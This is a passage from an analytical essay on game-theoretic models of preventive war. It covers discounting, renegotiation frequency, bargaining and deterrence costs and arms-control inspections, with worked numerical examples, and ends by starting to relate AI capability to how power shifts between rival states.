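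If D makes the offers, it fights in this example only when the cumulative condition holds. D can keep everything during R's rise as long as R would rather wait until it is stronger than fight for a share now. D then gets the best possible peace for D, which at δ = 0.95 is worth more to it than war.

With ten steps of 0.05, there is therefore peace whichever side makes the offers if δ is below about 0.917 (a yearly discount rate above 9 per cent, if each round lasts a year). If δ is above 0.963, there is war whichever side makes them. Between these values, at discount rates of roughly 4 to 9 per cent, there is peace if D makes the offers and war if R does. The running example's first comparison of a sudden jump with a gradual rise used δ = 0.9, which is partly why the gradual rise was peaceful.

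Krainin and Wiseman (2016), in *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems*, reached an even bleaker result. Their model has any number of countries, and each country's strength varies partly by chance and partly with how much it consumes. If the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and spreads quickly to the rest, even if no country starts out on a long rise in strength.

They found that two factors make peace easier to sustain among countries with limited patience: equal military strength and some mechanism that preserves any existing inequalities. The second factor concerns the same thing as the limit of 0.25 above. Unequal strength is less dangerous if both sides can rely on the inequality to last. Adding more countries has no consistent effect.

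### How patient governments are

Almost everything in these models now depends on the discount rate, which nobody has measured. In the ten-step example, lowering the yearly rate from just above 9 per cent to just below 3.8 per cent changes the outcome from peace to war, whichever side makes the offers. The right rate depends on whose patience counts. A leader who cares only about what happens while in office, and has a one-in-five chance of leaving each year, cannot have a yearly discount factor δ above 0.8, while one who cares about the country's position in fifty years' time may have a δ close to 1.

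The usual formula may also describe people badly. Streich and Levy (2007), in *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice*, complained that political scientists had mostly borrowed the economists' assumption of a constant discount factor. They collected evidence from behavioural research that people depart from it in regular ways:

- People's discount rates tend to fall with distance, so that a delay of a year matters more if it starts now than if it starts in ten years.
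- Preferences can reverse as a date approaches. Someone may plan to choose a larger, later reward and then take the smaller one when it is within reach.
- People discount small payoffs more heavily than large ones, and gains more heavily than losses.
- They prefer a sequence that gets better over time to one that gets worse.

Streich and Levy used a "quasi-hyperbolic" model to capture the first two patterns. It discounts every future round by the same extra factor, on top of ordinary discounting. Economists call this present bias. They applied the model to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better by cooperating but each can gain briefly by cheating. Present bias makes cooperation harder in this game than Axelrod had suggested, because the gain from cheating is immediate and the punishment comes later.

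The same bias can have the opposite effect in a preventive war. In the ten-step example with δ = 0.95, suppose R offers D the whole of the present round. Without present bias, D compares 11.2 from fighting now with 10.88 from taking the offer and fighting next round, so it fights. If D instead gives every future round half as much weight, fighting now is worth 5.88 and waiting is worth 5.94, so it waits. D still plans to attack next round, because the bias halves the weight of both that round and the one after it. But when the next round arrives, D faces much the same choice and puts off the war again. Each delay looks reasonable at the time, but by the end of the rise D has lost most of its power.

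The other patterns point in the opposite direction. R's rise is a large loss for D, so D may discount it less than it would a modest gain. The compensation that keeps the peace also comes in an order that people dislike, because D's share falls round by round, from 0.92 to 0.16 in the peaceful version of the running example. A government that hates seeing its position get worse may value that sequence less than the models assume, and R can't offer it one that improves.

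It is also uncertain how far the findings on present bias apply. Falling discount rates appeared mainly in one kind of experiment, and other designs that should have given the same result produced constant or even rising rates. *Forgiveness, cooperation, and present bias in the infinitely iterated Prisoner's dilemma* also qualifies the claim about cooperation. In theory and in simulations, present bias undermined lenient strategies such as tit-for-tat but had little effect on the "grim trigger", in which a player never cooperates again after a single betrayal. In Frendem and colleagues' grand bargain, D threatens to go to war if R arms even once. This threat resembles the grim trigger, so present bias might do less damage to such a bargain. Nobody seems to have tested this with shifting power.

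Patience may affect which policies leaders consider, as well as how much they value future benefits. Dvir (2021) argues that time horizons screen out some policies before a decision-maker weighs them, and that people with long horizons consider a larger and more varied set. If so, patient leaders, who have the most to fear from a slow decline, would also be the most likely to consider alternatives to war, such as an arms agreement or a new alliance. The models exclude these alternatives because D can only accept an offer, make one or fight.

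### Short horizons and rising powers

In *Over the Horizon* (2017), the political scientist David Edelstein makes the best-known historical argument about time horizons. He observes that rising and declining powers cooperate much more often than theories of preventive war predict. He argues that this is because leaders often discount the future heavily. They have urgent problems, and they would rather take the benefits of cooperation now than confront a threat that may be decades away.

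Each side faces what Edelstein calls a now-or-later dilemma. In the 1920s, Britain could take on the burden of restraining Germany at once or put it off, while Germany could aggressively try to reclaim its interests at once or wait. Edelstein argues that Britain was too preoccupied with short-term economic difficulties to address a possible long-term threat, and that the two countries cooperated a surprising amount because of how each settled its dilemma. His other cases include the rise of Bismarck's Germany, America's overtaking of Britain and the early Cold War.

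These cases fit the models well. A D with a high discount rate has little reason to fight over a slow decline, so one would expect a long peace while power shifts. But supporters of gradual change would prefer a different explanation for the peace of the 1920s. On this account, Britain and Germany got along because Britain was not looking ahead. A shift that suits a distracted government could alarm its successor, even if the speed of the shift has not changed.

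The evidence is weaker than the list of cases suggests. In *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, a largely admiring review for the Modern War Institute, Albert Wolf objects that Edelstein's book never explains how to measure a leader's time horizon. Without an independent measure, a researcher can easily infer a short horizon from a state's cooperation and then use that horizon to explain the cooperation. Wolf notes that other researchers have used substitutes such as the length of a leader's term or whether two states share a border. A shared border is at best a very indirect sign of how much a government cares about the future.

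Wolf's second objection is that the book takes China's continued rise for granted, although its growth could stall for many reasons. Doubts about a rival's growth complicate the earlier cases too. A British government that cooperated with Germany in the 1920s may have discounted the future heavily, but it may also have doubted that Germany would recover fully, or hoped that a recovered Germany would have limited aims. Any of these would make waiting attractive, so we can't tell from the decision to wait which of them explains it.

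### When the two sides discount differently

So far both sides have had the same discount factor. If their discount factors differ, a patient D is still readier to fight, but a patient R makes peace easier to keep. R will accept very little now in return for a strong position later, so D can keep more of the benefits while R rises.

The ten steps from 0.3 to 0.8 show both effects. D makes the offers, and war destroys a fifth of the benefits:

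| D's discount factor | R's discount factor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.96 | Peace |
| 0.96 | 0.80 | War |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | War |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | Peace |

In the first row, R is content to wait and receives nothing until its rise is over. Peace is worth 14.4 to D and war 14.0. In the second row, R cares much less about its future strength and threatens to fight unless it gets something at once. D has to concede 0.08 of the benefits in the first round, 0.12 in the second and more in each round after that. With these early concessions, peace is worth only 12.3 to D, so D attacks. The balance of power, the speed at which it shifts and the cost of war are the same in both rows.

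This agrees with Chadefaux's finding about a patient D and an impatient R. The last row shows an impatient D and a patient R. D gets everything for ten rounds, cares little about what happens afterwards, and values peace at 7.8 compared with 5.6 for war. Edelstein's account of the 1920s describes such a pair if Germany was willing to wait.

A change of government can move a case from one of these rows to another without any change in military power. An election in the declining state can bring in leaders who look further ahead, or a regime that badly needs an early success may take over in the rising state. Either change could make a slow shift dangerous halfway through. In the peaceful cases above, D benefits greatly from R's willingness to wait, but D cannot preserve that willingness or bind R's next government to it.

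## Whether renegotiating more often helps

A rise in p of 0.05 a year is about 0.004 a month, so R and D could make each step smaller by meeting every month instead of every year. This would make almost any shift safe if only the size of the step mattered, but a shorter round changes more than that. We can isolate the effect of round length by holding the speed of the shift (v) and the yearly discount rate (ρ) fixed and varying only the length of a round (h, in years).

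Each round then moves p by Δ = vh. With continuous compounding, the discount factor for a round is δ = e^(−ρh). Suppose also that the benefits in dispute arrive evenly, at one unit a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the whole stream has a present value of 20 units.

### Smaller steps, same decline

When war destroys a share d of the benefits, the one-round condition for certain war is

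δ(p + Δ) − p > d/(1 − d)

Since δ is less than 1, the left side is always less than Δ, which is vh. The condition therefore cannot hold if vh is below d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 in the running example. At v = 0.1, any round shorter than two and a half years rules it out. At v = 0.5, the round must be shorter than six months to guarantee this. By this test alone, the two sides could cope with a shift of any speed if they met often enough.

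Powell says the left side of his condition measures how far power shifts from one round to the next, and therefore how fast it shifts. The distance per round is equivalent to speed only if the length of a round stays fixed.

The cumulative condition, which comes from Krainin, uses R's discounted war value at a later date, and that date does not move when the two sides meet more often. Take the ten-year rise from 0.3 to 0.8 with a yearly discount factor of 0.98. A benefit ten years away then counts for 0.82 today, whether those ten years contain ten rounds or 120. The table compares the left sides of the two conditions, each of which implies certain war above 0.25:

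| Length of a round | Number of steps | One-round condition | Cumulative condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| 5 years | 2 | 0.197 | 0.354 |
| 1 year | 10 | 0.043 | 0.354 |
| 1 month | 120 | 0.004 | 0.354 |

Renegotiating more often brings the one-round figure close to zero but doesn't change the cumulative figure, because D still loses the same amount of power by the same date. Extra meetings can even make the cumulative condition slightly easier to satisfy, because each one is another date on which R could go to war.

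### The speed limit when R makes the offers

The cumulative condition identifies wars that no bargaining procedure could prevent. If R makes every offer, war can break out even when power shifts much more slowly because, as in Powell's handbook chapter, the most R can then promise D is everything at stake in the present round plus D's war value in the next round.

The speed at which this stops being enough follows in four steps, with all amounts as shares of the total:

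1. War now is worth (1 − d)(1 − p) to D. The whole of the present round is worth 1 − δ, and D's next war value is worth δ(1 − d)(1 − p − Δ) today.
2. D fights if (1 − d)(1 − p) > (1 − δ) + δ(1 − d)(1 − p − Δ).
3. Collecting terms and dividing by 1 − d gives δΔ > (1 − δ)[p + d/(1 − d)].
4. When h is small, δ is close to 1, 1 − δ is close to ρh, and Δ is vh. The h on each side cancels.

As rounds shrink, war therefore follows whenever

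v > ρ[p + d/(1 − d)]

With p = 0.3, d = 0.2 and ρ = 5 per cent, the limit is 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.0275, or 2.75 percentage points a year. At that speed, a rise from 0.3 to 0.8 would take about eighteen years. The limit is proportional to the discount rate, so at 1 per cent it is 0.55 points a year, and the same rise would have to take about ninety years.

The length of the round cancels out because a shorter round reduces both what D stands to lose and what R can offer. The table shows how much R must hand over in the first round to stop D from attacking, and the most it could hand over, when v = 0.05 and ρ = 5 per cent. Both amounts are in years' worth of benefits.

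| Length of a round | R must hand over | R has available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.31 | 0.98 |
| 1 month | 0.113 | 0.083 |

In both cases R has only about three quarters of what it needs to compensate D. Monthly talks cut D's loss to roughly a twelfth, but they also leave R with only one month's benefits to offer.

As in Powell's 1999 model, a steady rise that is slow enough to be safe at the start stays safe, because the limit goes up as R gets stronger. The limit reaches 3.75 points a year at p = 0.5.

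If D makes all the offers, the limit is much higher. At 5 per cent, a rise from 0.3 to 0.8 then leads to war only if v is above about 6.7 points a year, so that the rise takes less than seven and a half years. This limit comes from the cumulative condition, so shorter rounds do not change it either. Other ways of sharing the right to make offers should produce limits between the two.

Powell's view that economic growth shifts power too slowly to cause a preventive war also depends on the discount rate. In the earlier calculation, R gained about 1.6 points in the first year of rapid growth. If R makes the offers and war destroys a fifth of the benefits, this gain is well below the limit of 3.75 points at a discount rate of 5 per cent. At 2 per cent, the limit falls to 1.5 points, and the same growth would lead to war.

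### A longer round also binds R for longer

For rounds that are not very short, step 3 gives the exact limit. With ρ = 5 per cent and p = 0.3, it rises with the length of the round:

| Length of a round | Fastest rise that R can make peacefully, in points a year |
|---|---|
| Close to zero | 2.75 |
| 1 month | 2.76 |
| 1 year | 2.82 |
| 5 years | 3.12 |
| 10 years | 3.57 |

Longer rounds are slightly safer because a division binds for the whole round. The usual reasoning implies that they should be more dangerous, since power shifts more in each one.

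Suppose p rises by 3 points a year. War now is worth 11.2 to D. With one-year rounds, R can offer at most everything for one year, after which D's war value is based on p = 0.33. Together these are worth 11.17, so D attacks. With a five-year round, D gets everything for five years, after which its war value is based on p = 0.45. Together these are worth 11.28, so D accepts.

The difference comes from the later years of the deal. At first, R could give D everything it has and still fall slightly short of compensating D for waiting. After about twenty months, R is strong enough to satisfy D with less than everything, and it would start keeping some of the benefits if it could reopen the terms. The five-year deal prevents this, so the extra that D receives in the later years makes up for the shortfall at the start. Only R has to be prevented from reopening the deal, because D has no wish to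 attack partway through, while the most valuable part of the bargain for D is still to come.

A faster rise requires a longer commitment. For the ten-year rise from 0.3 to 0.8, the first deal would have to give D everything for about thirteen years. R would still do better than by fighting, with prospects worth 8.8 rather than 4.8. But R would have to keep giving D everything for about three years after reaching its full strength, and nobody could make it do so.

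Short rounds cause trouble in two other situations. One is a temporary fall in benefits, like the recession in Powell's handbook chapter. Suppose v is 0.02, below the limit. With monthly rounds, R must pass on about 88 per cent of an ordinary month's benefits to keep D from attacking. If benefits drop to 80 per cent of normal for one month, R does not have enough to pass on, and D attacks. With yearly rounds, the benefits from the other eleven months easily make up the shortfall. A state with savings could also make up the shortfall under monthly rounds, but the model does not include savings.

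In the other situation, concessions come in pieces. In the earlier example of salami tactics from Fearon's 1996 model, R took a slice of 0.01 of the territory each round. If those rounds lasted a year, switching to monthly rounds would shrink each slice to about 0.0008, and R would still gain territory at about the same yearly pace.

Suppose the smallest piece that can change hands is 0.005, perhaps a single valley. D gives it up if rounds are yearly, but would rather fight if they are monthly, because it would get only a month of peace before facing a stronger R with a new demand. As with Fearon's river, the border then stays where it is unless R prefers fighting to its present share. This calculation assumes that R can turn a valley into military strength within a month. Given Fearon's warning about short rounds, it might take a year, in which case monthly talks would not make R stronger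 any sooner.

### Models with continuous bargaining

A few models do not assume long rounds, though none covers quite this case. The closest is in Schwarz and Sonin's *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (2004). In their model, a potential aggressor can start a war at any moment, and a weaker country can change the rate at which it pays the aggressor to stay at peace. They conclude that a continuous stream of payments preserves peace better than a single large payment.

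Suppose war is worth 4.8 to the aggressor. If the weaker country hands over 4.8 at once, the aggressor can keep the money and then threaten war again. If the weaker country instead pays 0.24 a year indefinitely, which is worth the same at a 5 per cent discount rate, an attack would end the payments, so the aggressor continues to have a reason to hold back. The weaker country has a reason to keep paying as long as it expects a missed payment to bring war. Schwarz and Sonin mention medieval cities that bought peace from stronger neighbours with yearly contributions.

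They prove that such a stream can keep the peace even if the payments make the aggressor stronger, provided that neither side is averse to risk. If both are risk-averse, the payments may fail to prevent war. The weaker country may care so much about survival that it will not pay for its own gradual elimination, while the stronger one may gain little from the last of its rival's wealth. War is then possible even if nothing besides the payments is shifting power.

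Their result gives a good reason to spread concessions over time, but it concerns attacks by the stronger side rather than preventive war. In their model, the weaker country pays the stronger one, as when D makes concessions to a rising R, and the payments remove the stronger country's reason to attack. D is the side that would start a preventive war, whereas the weaker country in their model can only provoke a war by paying too little. Power also moves only through the payments, so there is no outside trend whose yearly speed could be held fixed.

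Kim and Morrow's model does have such a trend, and the steady concessions they expect from the declining state resemble continual renegotiation. But Fearon objects that their declining state can fight only after the rising state has challenged it, which rules out preventive war by assumption. The model also has no explicit bargaining. Its wars come from the two sides' different attitudes to the changing risks of war, and Kim and Morrow say that the expected shift in power provides no separate motive for fighting.

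Fearon says in his paper that his general results on where the bargaining leads still hold if there are many offers within a round, even with some discounting between them. That covers negotiators who talk more often about the same deal, but not deals that bind for a shorter time.

A brief search found no published model that shortens the rounds while keeping the yearly speed of an outside shift fixed and letting D attack first. The limit of ρ[p + d/(1 − d)] follows from Powell's assumptions, but he does not state it. A model with a different rule for making offers could give a different answer.

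### How long a fixed deal stays acceptable

Frequent talks are more useful against another problem, which is that a fixed deal can go stale. As p rises, the bargaining range moves up at a speed of (1 − d)v a year, while its width stays at d. A deal that starts at the top of the range, where R gets as much as D will accept, therefore stays inside it for

d/[(1 − d)v] years

Suppose p = 0.3 and the two sides agree to give R 0.44, the top of the range in the running example. At v = 0.1, p reaches 0.55 after two and a half years. R's war value is then 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44, so from that point R would rather fight than keep the same share forever. At v = 0.5, R reaches that point after six months. A deal in the middle of the range lasts half as long, and one that gives R only its war value fails as soon as p starts to rise.

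This formula also gives the longest round certain to pass the one-round test, because both calculations compare how far the range moves with how wide it is. But the stale deal leaves R with too little now, while a preventive war starts because D expects to have too little later. The next table shows both, with d = 0.2 and p = 0.3 at the start. The last column assumes that rounds are very short and that R makes the offers.

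| Speed of the shift, per year | Longest that a fixed deal stays in range | D attacks at the start if the yearly discount rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0275 | 9 years | 5% |
| 0.05 | 5 years | 9% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 years | 18% |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 91% |

At a discount rate of 5 per cent, if a rise in power is slow enough to be peaceful, a well-chosen deal stays acceptable to both sides for at least nine years. If the rise were fast enough to require new terms every few months, D would attack before the first revision.

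The middle column is only a rough guide, since it compares a permanent share with war today and ignores what each side expects later. While R is gaining strength quickly, it may put up with a stale deal, because a war will be worth more to it if it waits. In the five-year bargain described above, R starts with nothing, which is below its range, but still prefers the bargain to war. D may attack over a deal that is well inside the range if it expects R to reopen the terms soon. A stale deal is most dangerous when R's rise slows or stops, because R then has no reason to wait.

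Revising the terms can make peace possible in two kinds of case. In the first, D cares little about the distant future. The leader in the earlier example, with a one-in-five chance of leaving office each year, has a discount rate of at least 22 per cent. If R makes the offers, such a leader would tolerate a rise of up to about 12 points a year. At 10 points a year, peace would be possible, but a fixed deal would fail within two and a half years unless the two sides revised it first.

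The second case is a fast rise that soon stops, with D making the offers. Suppose p goes from 0.3 to 0.5 in about five months. The total shift is too small to meet the cumulative condition, and D prefers peace. But R's war value rises from 0.24 to 0.40, so an old division that gave R 0.30 would leave R ready to fight once its rise had stopped. D needs to notice the shift and offer R better terms within months.

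Governments can talk often and still make long commitments. Two governments could review a five-year division every month and change it only if both agreed. If p rose faster than they had expected, D could offer R more before R preferred to fight. Otherwise the original terms would stand. If R could reopen the division every month on its own, D would have much less protection. If p rose by 3 points a year, R and D would keep the peace under the first arrangement and go to war under the second, even though they would meet equally often.

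## When bargaining and keeping the peace are costly

Two governments that review a division of benefits every month need negotiators, briefings and agreed positions each time. They must also pay for the forces that deter an attack in the meantime. Both costs reduce what the two sides save by avoiding war, but Fearon's and Powell's main models leave them out.

### Paying before the talks begin

Anderlini and Felli (2001), in *Costly Bargaining and Renegotiation*, showed that two sides with complete information may not negotiate even when peace would save far more than talks cost. In their model, two parties can share a prize worth 1 if they agree how to divide it. They take turns making offers, and before each round both must decide whether to pay to attend. If either stays away, nothing happens until the next round. The payment represents the value of whatever else they could have done with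 the time.

By the time anyone makes an offer, both parties have paid and cannot get the money back. The party making the offer therefore has no reason to cover the other's costs. It offers just enough to stop the other from refusing and making its own offer next round. A deal is possible only if, for each party,

its discount factor × (1 − both parties' costs) ≥ its own cost

Suppose δ = 0.9 and attending costs party A 0.5 and party B 0.1. A deal would leave 0.4 after costs. When B makes the offer, A can expect at most 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, which is less than its cost of 0.5, so A stays away. A would attend the rounds in which it makes the offer, but B stays away from those, because B cannot count on talks in the next round and A therefore has no need to offer it much. They never agree, which leaves both worse off. If A's cost were 0.4, they could reach a deal.

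The rule for who makes the offer matters here too. If a coin toss decided this after both had paid, each would get half of the prize on average, and A would be willing to pay 0.5 to attend.

In most of the earlier examples, one side makes every offer and leaves the other exactly its war value. The other side gains nothing from attending the talks, so even a tiny cost of attending would keep it away. Anderlini and Felli find the same problem when the number of rounds is fixed in advance. Whoever receives the last offer would get nothing and so does not attend, and no deal is possible in that round. By the same reasoning, no deal is possible in any earlier round.

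Governments can solve part of this problem easily. The side making the offers can send its delegation to the other's capital, or make a small concession before the talks start. Compensating a leader who loses support at home just for agreeing to talk is harder.

If there is no last round and bargaining costs are low enough, the parties can reach a deal because each expects the talks to collapse if it stays away. But a collapse hurts both, so both would like to forget the quarrel and start again. Anderlini and Felli model this as a chance that the parties forget everything so far. If that chance is high enough, they never reach a deal, however small the costs, because a party about to receive an offer can skip the round and expect the same terms later as if it had attended and refused.

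This is their bleakest result, and it depends on the parties being unable to tell an absence from a refusal. Governments usually can.

### Holding out for better terms

Delay is another cost of bargaining. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides cooperation into two stages. States first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, each holding out for the one it prefers. Once one side gives way, both must resist the temptation to cheat on the deal.

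Caring about the future makes a deal easier to keep, as in Axelrod's work on tit-for-tat, but harder to reach. A patient state values a better deal more and loses comparatively little by waiting another month for it.

In Fearon's own example, the side that gets its way gains 1 a year from the agreement, the other gains nothing, and each loses 5 a year until they agree. The table adds an assumption that a cheater gains 10 a year until the other side notices. The delays are for the equilibrium in which the states waste the most time:

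| Yearly discount rate | Agreement holds if the other side notices cheating within | Average time to reach agreement | Chance of agreement within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 years | 6 months | 86% |
| 10% | 4 years | 1 year | 63% |
| 5% | 8 years | 2 years | 39% |
| 1% | 41 years | 10 years | 10% |

Patience therefore lowers the speed of power shift at which D would rather attack, and it can also slow the talks meant to prevent that attack. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) calls a shift rapid only if no negotiation can occur before the advantage has passed to the other side. By that definition, a one-year shift is rapid if the governments need two years to agree, but not if they need a month. If p rises by 0.1 a year, the best fixed deal would have stayed acceptable for two and a half years, only six months longer than a two-year stalemate.

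Fearon also finds that states agree sooner when the gains from cooperation will last only a limited time, because they have less to gain by holding out. This favours short deals. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, winning an extra 0.1 of the benefits for ever is worth two years' total benefits, while winning it for two years is worth only 0.19 of one year's. The advantage of short deals disappears if each division becomes the starting point for the next, because a concession then lasts much longer than the deal.

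The delays also depend on the assumption that only two deals are possible. When states can offer any compromise and have complete information, they usually agree at once. Fearon concedes that theory doesn't clearly predict whether they will do so when they have private information. He argues that governments often act as if they had few options, because a new offer may require a new consensus among ministries and interest groups.

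The case studies he cites tend to support his emphasis on bargaining. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, for example, found little sign that fear of cheating hampered the 1978 Bonn economic summit. But because governments seldom begin serious talks if they expect the other side to cheat, studies of actual negotiations make enforcement look easier than it is.

### How often talks are worth their cost

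Even talks that succeed immediately can be too frequent to be worth holding. Suppose each round uses up a share k of one year's benefits, counting both sides' losses. Talks every h years then use up k/h a year. Peace saves a share d of each year's benefits, so talks are worth holding only if k/h is less than d, meaning h is more than k/d. With k = 0.01 and d = 0.2, talks must be more than 0.05 years apart, or about 18 days. Monthly talks would use up 0.12 of the 0.20 that peace saves each year.

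A faster shift requires more frequent talks, since a fixed deal lasts at most d/[(1 − d)v] years. This equals the shortest worthwhile interval when

v = d²/[(1 − d)k]

At k = 0.01 that speed is 5 a year, fast enough to take p from 0 to 1 in about ten weeks. But this comparison is too generous. If talks use up part of what peace saves, the bargaining range is narrower and a fixed deal expires sooner. A workable interval has to satisfy

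(1 − d)vh ≤ d − k/h

The left side is how far the range moves before the next talks, and the right side is how wide it is once the two sides have paid for them. Some interval satisfies this only if v is no more than a quarter of the first limit:

| Cost of a round of talks (k) | Shortest worthwhile interval | Fastest shift with any workable interval, per year | Time for p to rise from 0.3 to 0.8 at that speed |
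|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18 days | 1.25 | 5 months |
| 0.05 | 3 months | 0.25 | 2 years |
| 0.10 | 6 months | 0.125 | 4 years |

These speeds are well above 2.75 points a year, the speed at which D attacks if R makes the offers and the discount rate is 5 per cent. In that case, D would attack at speeds too low for the cost of talks to be the obstacle. The cost matters more when D makes the offers or cares little about the distant future, because preventive war is then less likely.

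The two sides can also hold fewer talks by planning ahead. If both expect p to rise by 0.1 a year, one agreement can raise R's share by 0.08 a year automatically. Neither then has to rely on a promise that the other will want to break, because the share always stays within the range. They need new talks only if the shift differs from the forecast. A rise that soon stops may need only one revision, which the two sides can bear even if k is high.

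### When deterrence costs more than war

Two rival states must each spend part of their resources on arms to deter the other, however they schedule their talks. Powell describes in a 2006 article how this cost can cause a war even when the states' relative power is not changing. A state that wins a war eliminates its rival and can spend that money on something else.

Take two equal states that each have half of the benefits and an even chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of them. War is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 to each. If deterrence costs each state 0.08 a year, peace is worth 0.42 and neither attacks. If it costs 0.12, peace is worth only 0.38 and both would rather fight. For very patient states, war follows whenever

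d < the two states' combined spending on arms + the advantage of attacking

The last term arises because a state that plans to attack can arm for the attack before its rival responds. If this raises the attacker's chance of winning from 50 to 53 per cent, attacking is worth 0.424, and peace cannot hold even if arms cost each state 0.08.

Both states would gain by agreeing to disarm, but each would then be tempted to rearm and attack, so Powell treats this as another commitment problem. The players in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment faced a similar choice, and most fought when the game was likely to continue.

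Spending on arms also makes a shift in power more dangerous. If R and D together spend a share m of the benefits on arms, and the winner of a war could stop this spending, peace saves only d − m. The next table repeats earlier calculations with this smaller saving, for p = 0.3, d = 0.2 and a discount rate of 5 per cent. The last column assumes that R makes the offers and that rounds are very short.

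| Combined cost of arms (m) | Width of the bargaining range | Longest that a fixed deal stays in range if v = 0.05 | Fastest rise that R can make peacefully, in points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5 years | 2.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.5 years | 2.13 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 15 months | 1.81 |

If D makes the offers, the limit on R's total gain falls too. With m = 0.10, a lasting rise in p of a little over 0.125 causes war between very patient states, however small the steps. Without arms costs, the rise would have to exceed 0.25.

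Powell's historical example is a 1953 letter from President Dwight Eisenhower to his secretary of state. Eisenhower thought that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but feared that the cost of doing so indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to dictatorship. The United States did not attack. The Soviet nuclear force was also growing, so Eisenhower's concern may have reflected fear of decline as well as the burden of deterrence.

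The cost of keeping the peace probably has to be unusually high to cause a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put military spending in 2016 at about 2.2 per cent of the world's output, far less than a major war would destroy. But this spending should be compared with the benefits in dispute, which may be a small part of what the two states produce.

In Powell's model, the winner of a war can also stop arming because the loser no longer exists. Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, of which 67 ended without total victory for either side. After such a war, the threat may remain, along with the cost of deterring it.

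They also question whether shifting power is enough to explain war. In their model, war is a series of battles, and the two sides can negotiate before each one at no cost. A surprise attack gives a large advantage. The threat of a long war in response could deter it, but both sides would want to settle soon after the first battle, so neither believes the other's threat to keep fighting. A state may therefore attack because it expects peace to return quickly.

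### Inspections that reveal weaknesses

An agreement to limit arms would save much of the cost of deterrence, yet such agreements are rare. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating. A state could ease that fear by letting its rival inspect its bases and factories, but Coe and Vaynman argue that it often refuses because inspectors would also learn things that would help the rival win a war.

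In their model, one state (corresponding to R) can secretly invest in arms while another (corresponding to D) watches it. An agreement requires inspections that catch enough cheating to keep R honest but don't reveal so much that D would rather attack.

The running example can show how the two requirements conflict. Let δ = 0.95, so that the benefits are worth 20 in all. In each round, a secret investment costs R 0.15 and has a one-in-five chance of raising p from 0.3 to 0.8. Without an agreement, D attacks at once, and the expected values are 4.8 for R and 11.2 for D. An agreement can give R more than 4.8 as a reward for not arming. If D catches R cheating, R expels the inspectors and the two fight with p still at 0.3.

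| Chance of catching R in each round that it cheats | Least that R must get to stay honest | Most that D can keep | D attacks if inspections raise its chance of winning from 70% to more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.1 | 11.9 | 75% |
| 60% | 6.9 | 13.1 | 82% |
| 90% | 6.4 | 13.6 | 85% |

If inspections have less than about a 20 per cent chance of catching R, no agreement is possible, even if they reveal nothing else. Stricter inspections let D keep more, so D would need a greater advantage to prefer war. But they also reveal more, which can give D that advantage. If inspections that catch R 60 per cent of the time raise D's chance of winning to 85 per cent, D attacks. Looser inspections would reveal less, but D would also need less of an advantage to prefer war.

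Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three periods that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries:

- Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.
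- Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreements covered large warships, which each side could count by spying.
- During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without entering the other's territory.

Other scholars put more weight on domestic opposition to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that opponents at home are hard to satisfy because the other side refuses intrusive inspections. The cases fit their account, but some of that opposition might have remained even if inspections had revealed nothing useful. Their theory also treats an arms race and a war as the same kind of costly response, so it is better at explaining why agreements fail than which of the two will follow.

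Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that this conflict is worse when the inspected technology has many civilian and military uses. Inspectors who visit a shipyard to count battleships may also see other naval and commercial vessels, whereas long-range rockets have few other uses. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that satellites and AI can make it easier to verify an agreement but also easier to gain a military advantage from the same information, so new technology does not necessarily help.

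*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this argument to a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs. To check that a run stayed below a limit, a monitor might need data on how many chips there are, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The same data could show how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Daley suggests designing the monitoring so that the inspected country can verify exactly what leaves its facilities, but he doubts that anyone can yet guarantee this against a hostile state.

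Better instruments would not settle how much monitoring is enough. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. An international group of scientists later spent two decades developing methods for verifying a full ban. Daley considers that pace far too slow for AI.

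## How fast AI could shift power between rivals

The limits in the earlier sections concern p, R's chance of winning a war, but nobody measures how AI changes p. Researchers measure how quickly AI systems improve and how far some developers trail others. To convert those figures into a change in p, they would have to assume how AI capability affects the chance of winning a war.

### From capability to the odds of war

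Economists call such an assumption a contest function, which gives each side's chance of winning based on what both sides put in. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) had military combat in mind as well as elections and lawsuits. He contrasted functions that depend on the ratio of the two sides' efforts with those that depend on the difference.

Write x for R's AI capability and y for D's. The standard ratio function, which *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023) gives for contests in general, is

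p = xᵃ/(xᵃ + yᵃ)

The exponent *a* determines how strongly a lead in capability affects the odds of winning. If *a* = 1, a side with twice its rival's capability has a two-in-three chance of winning.

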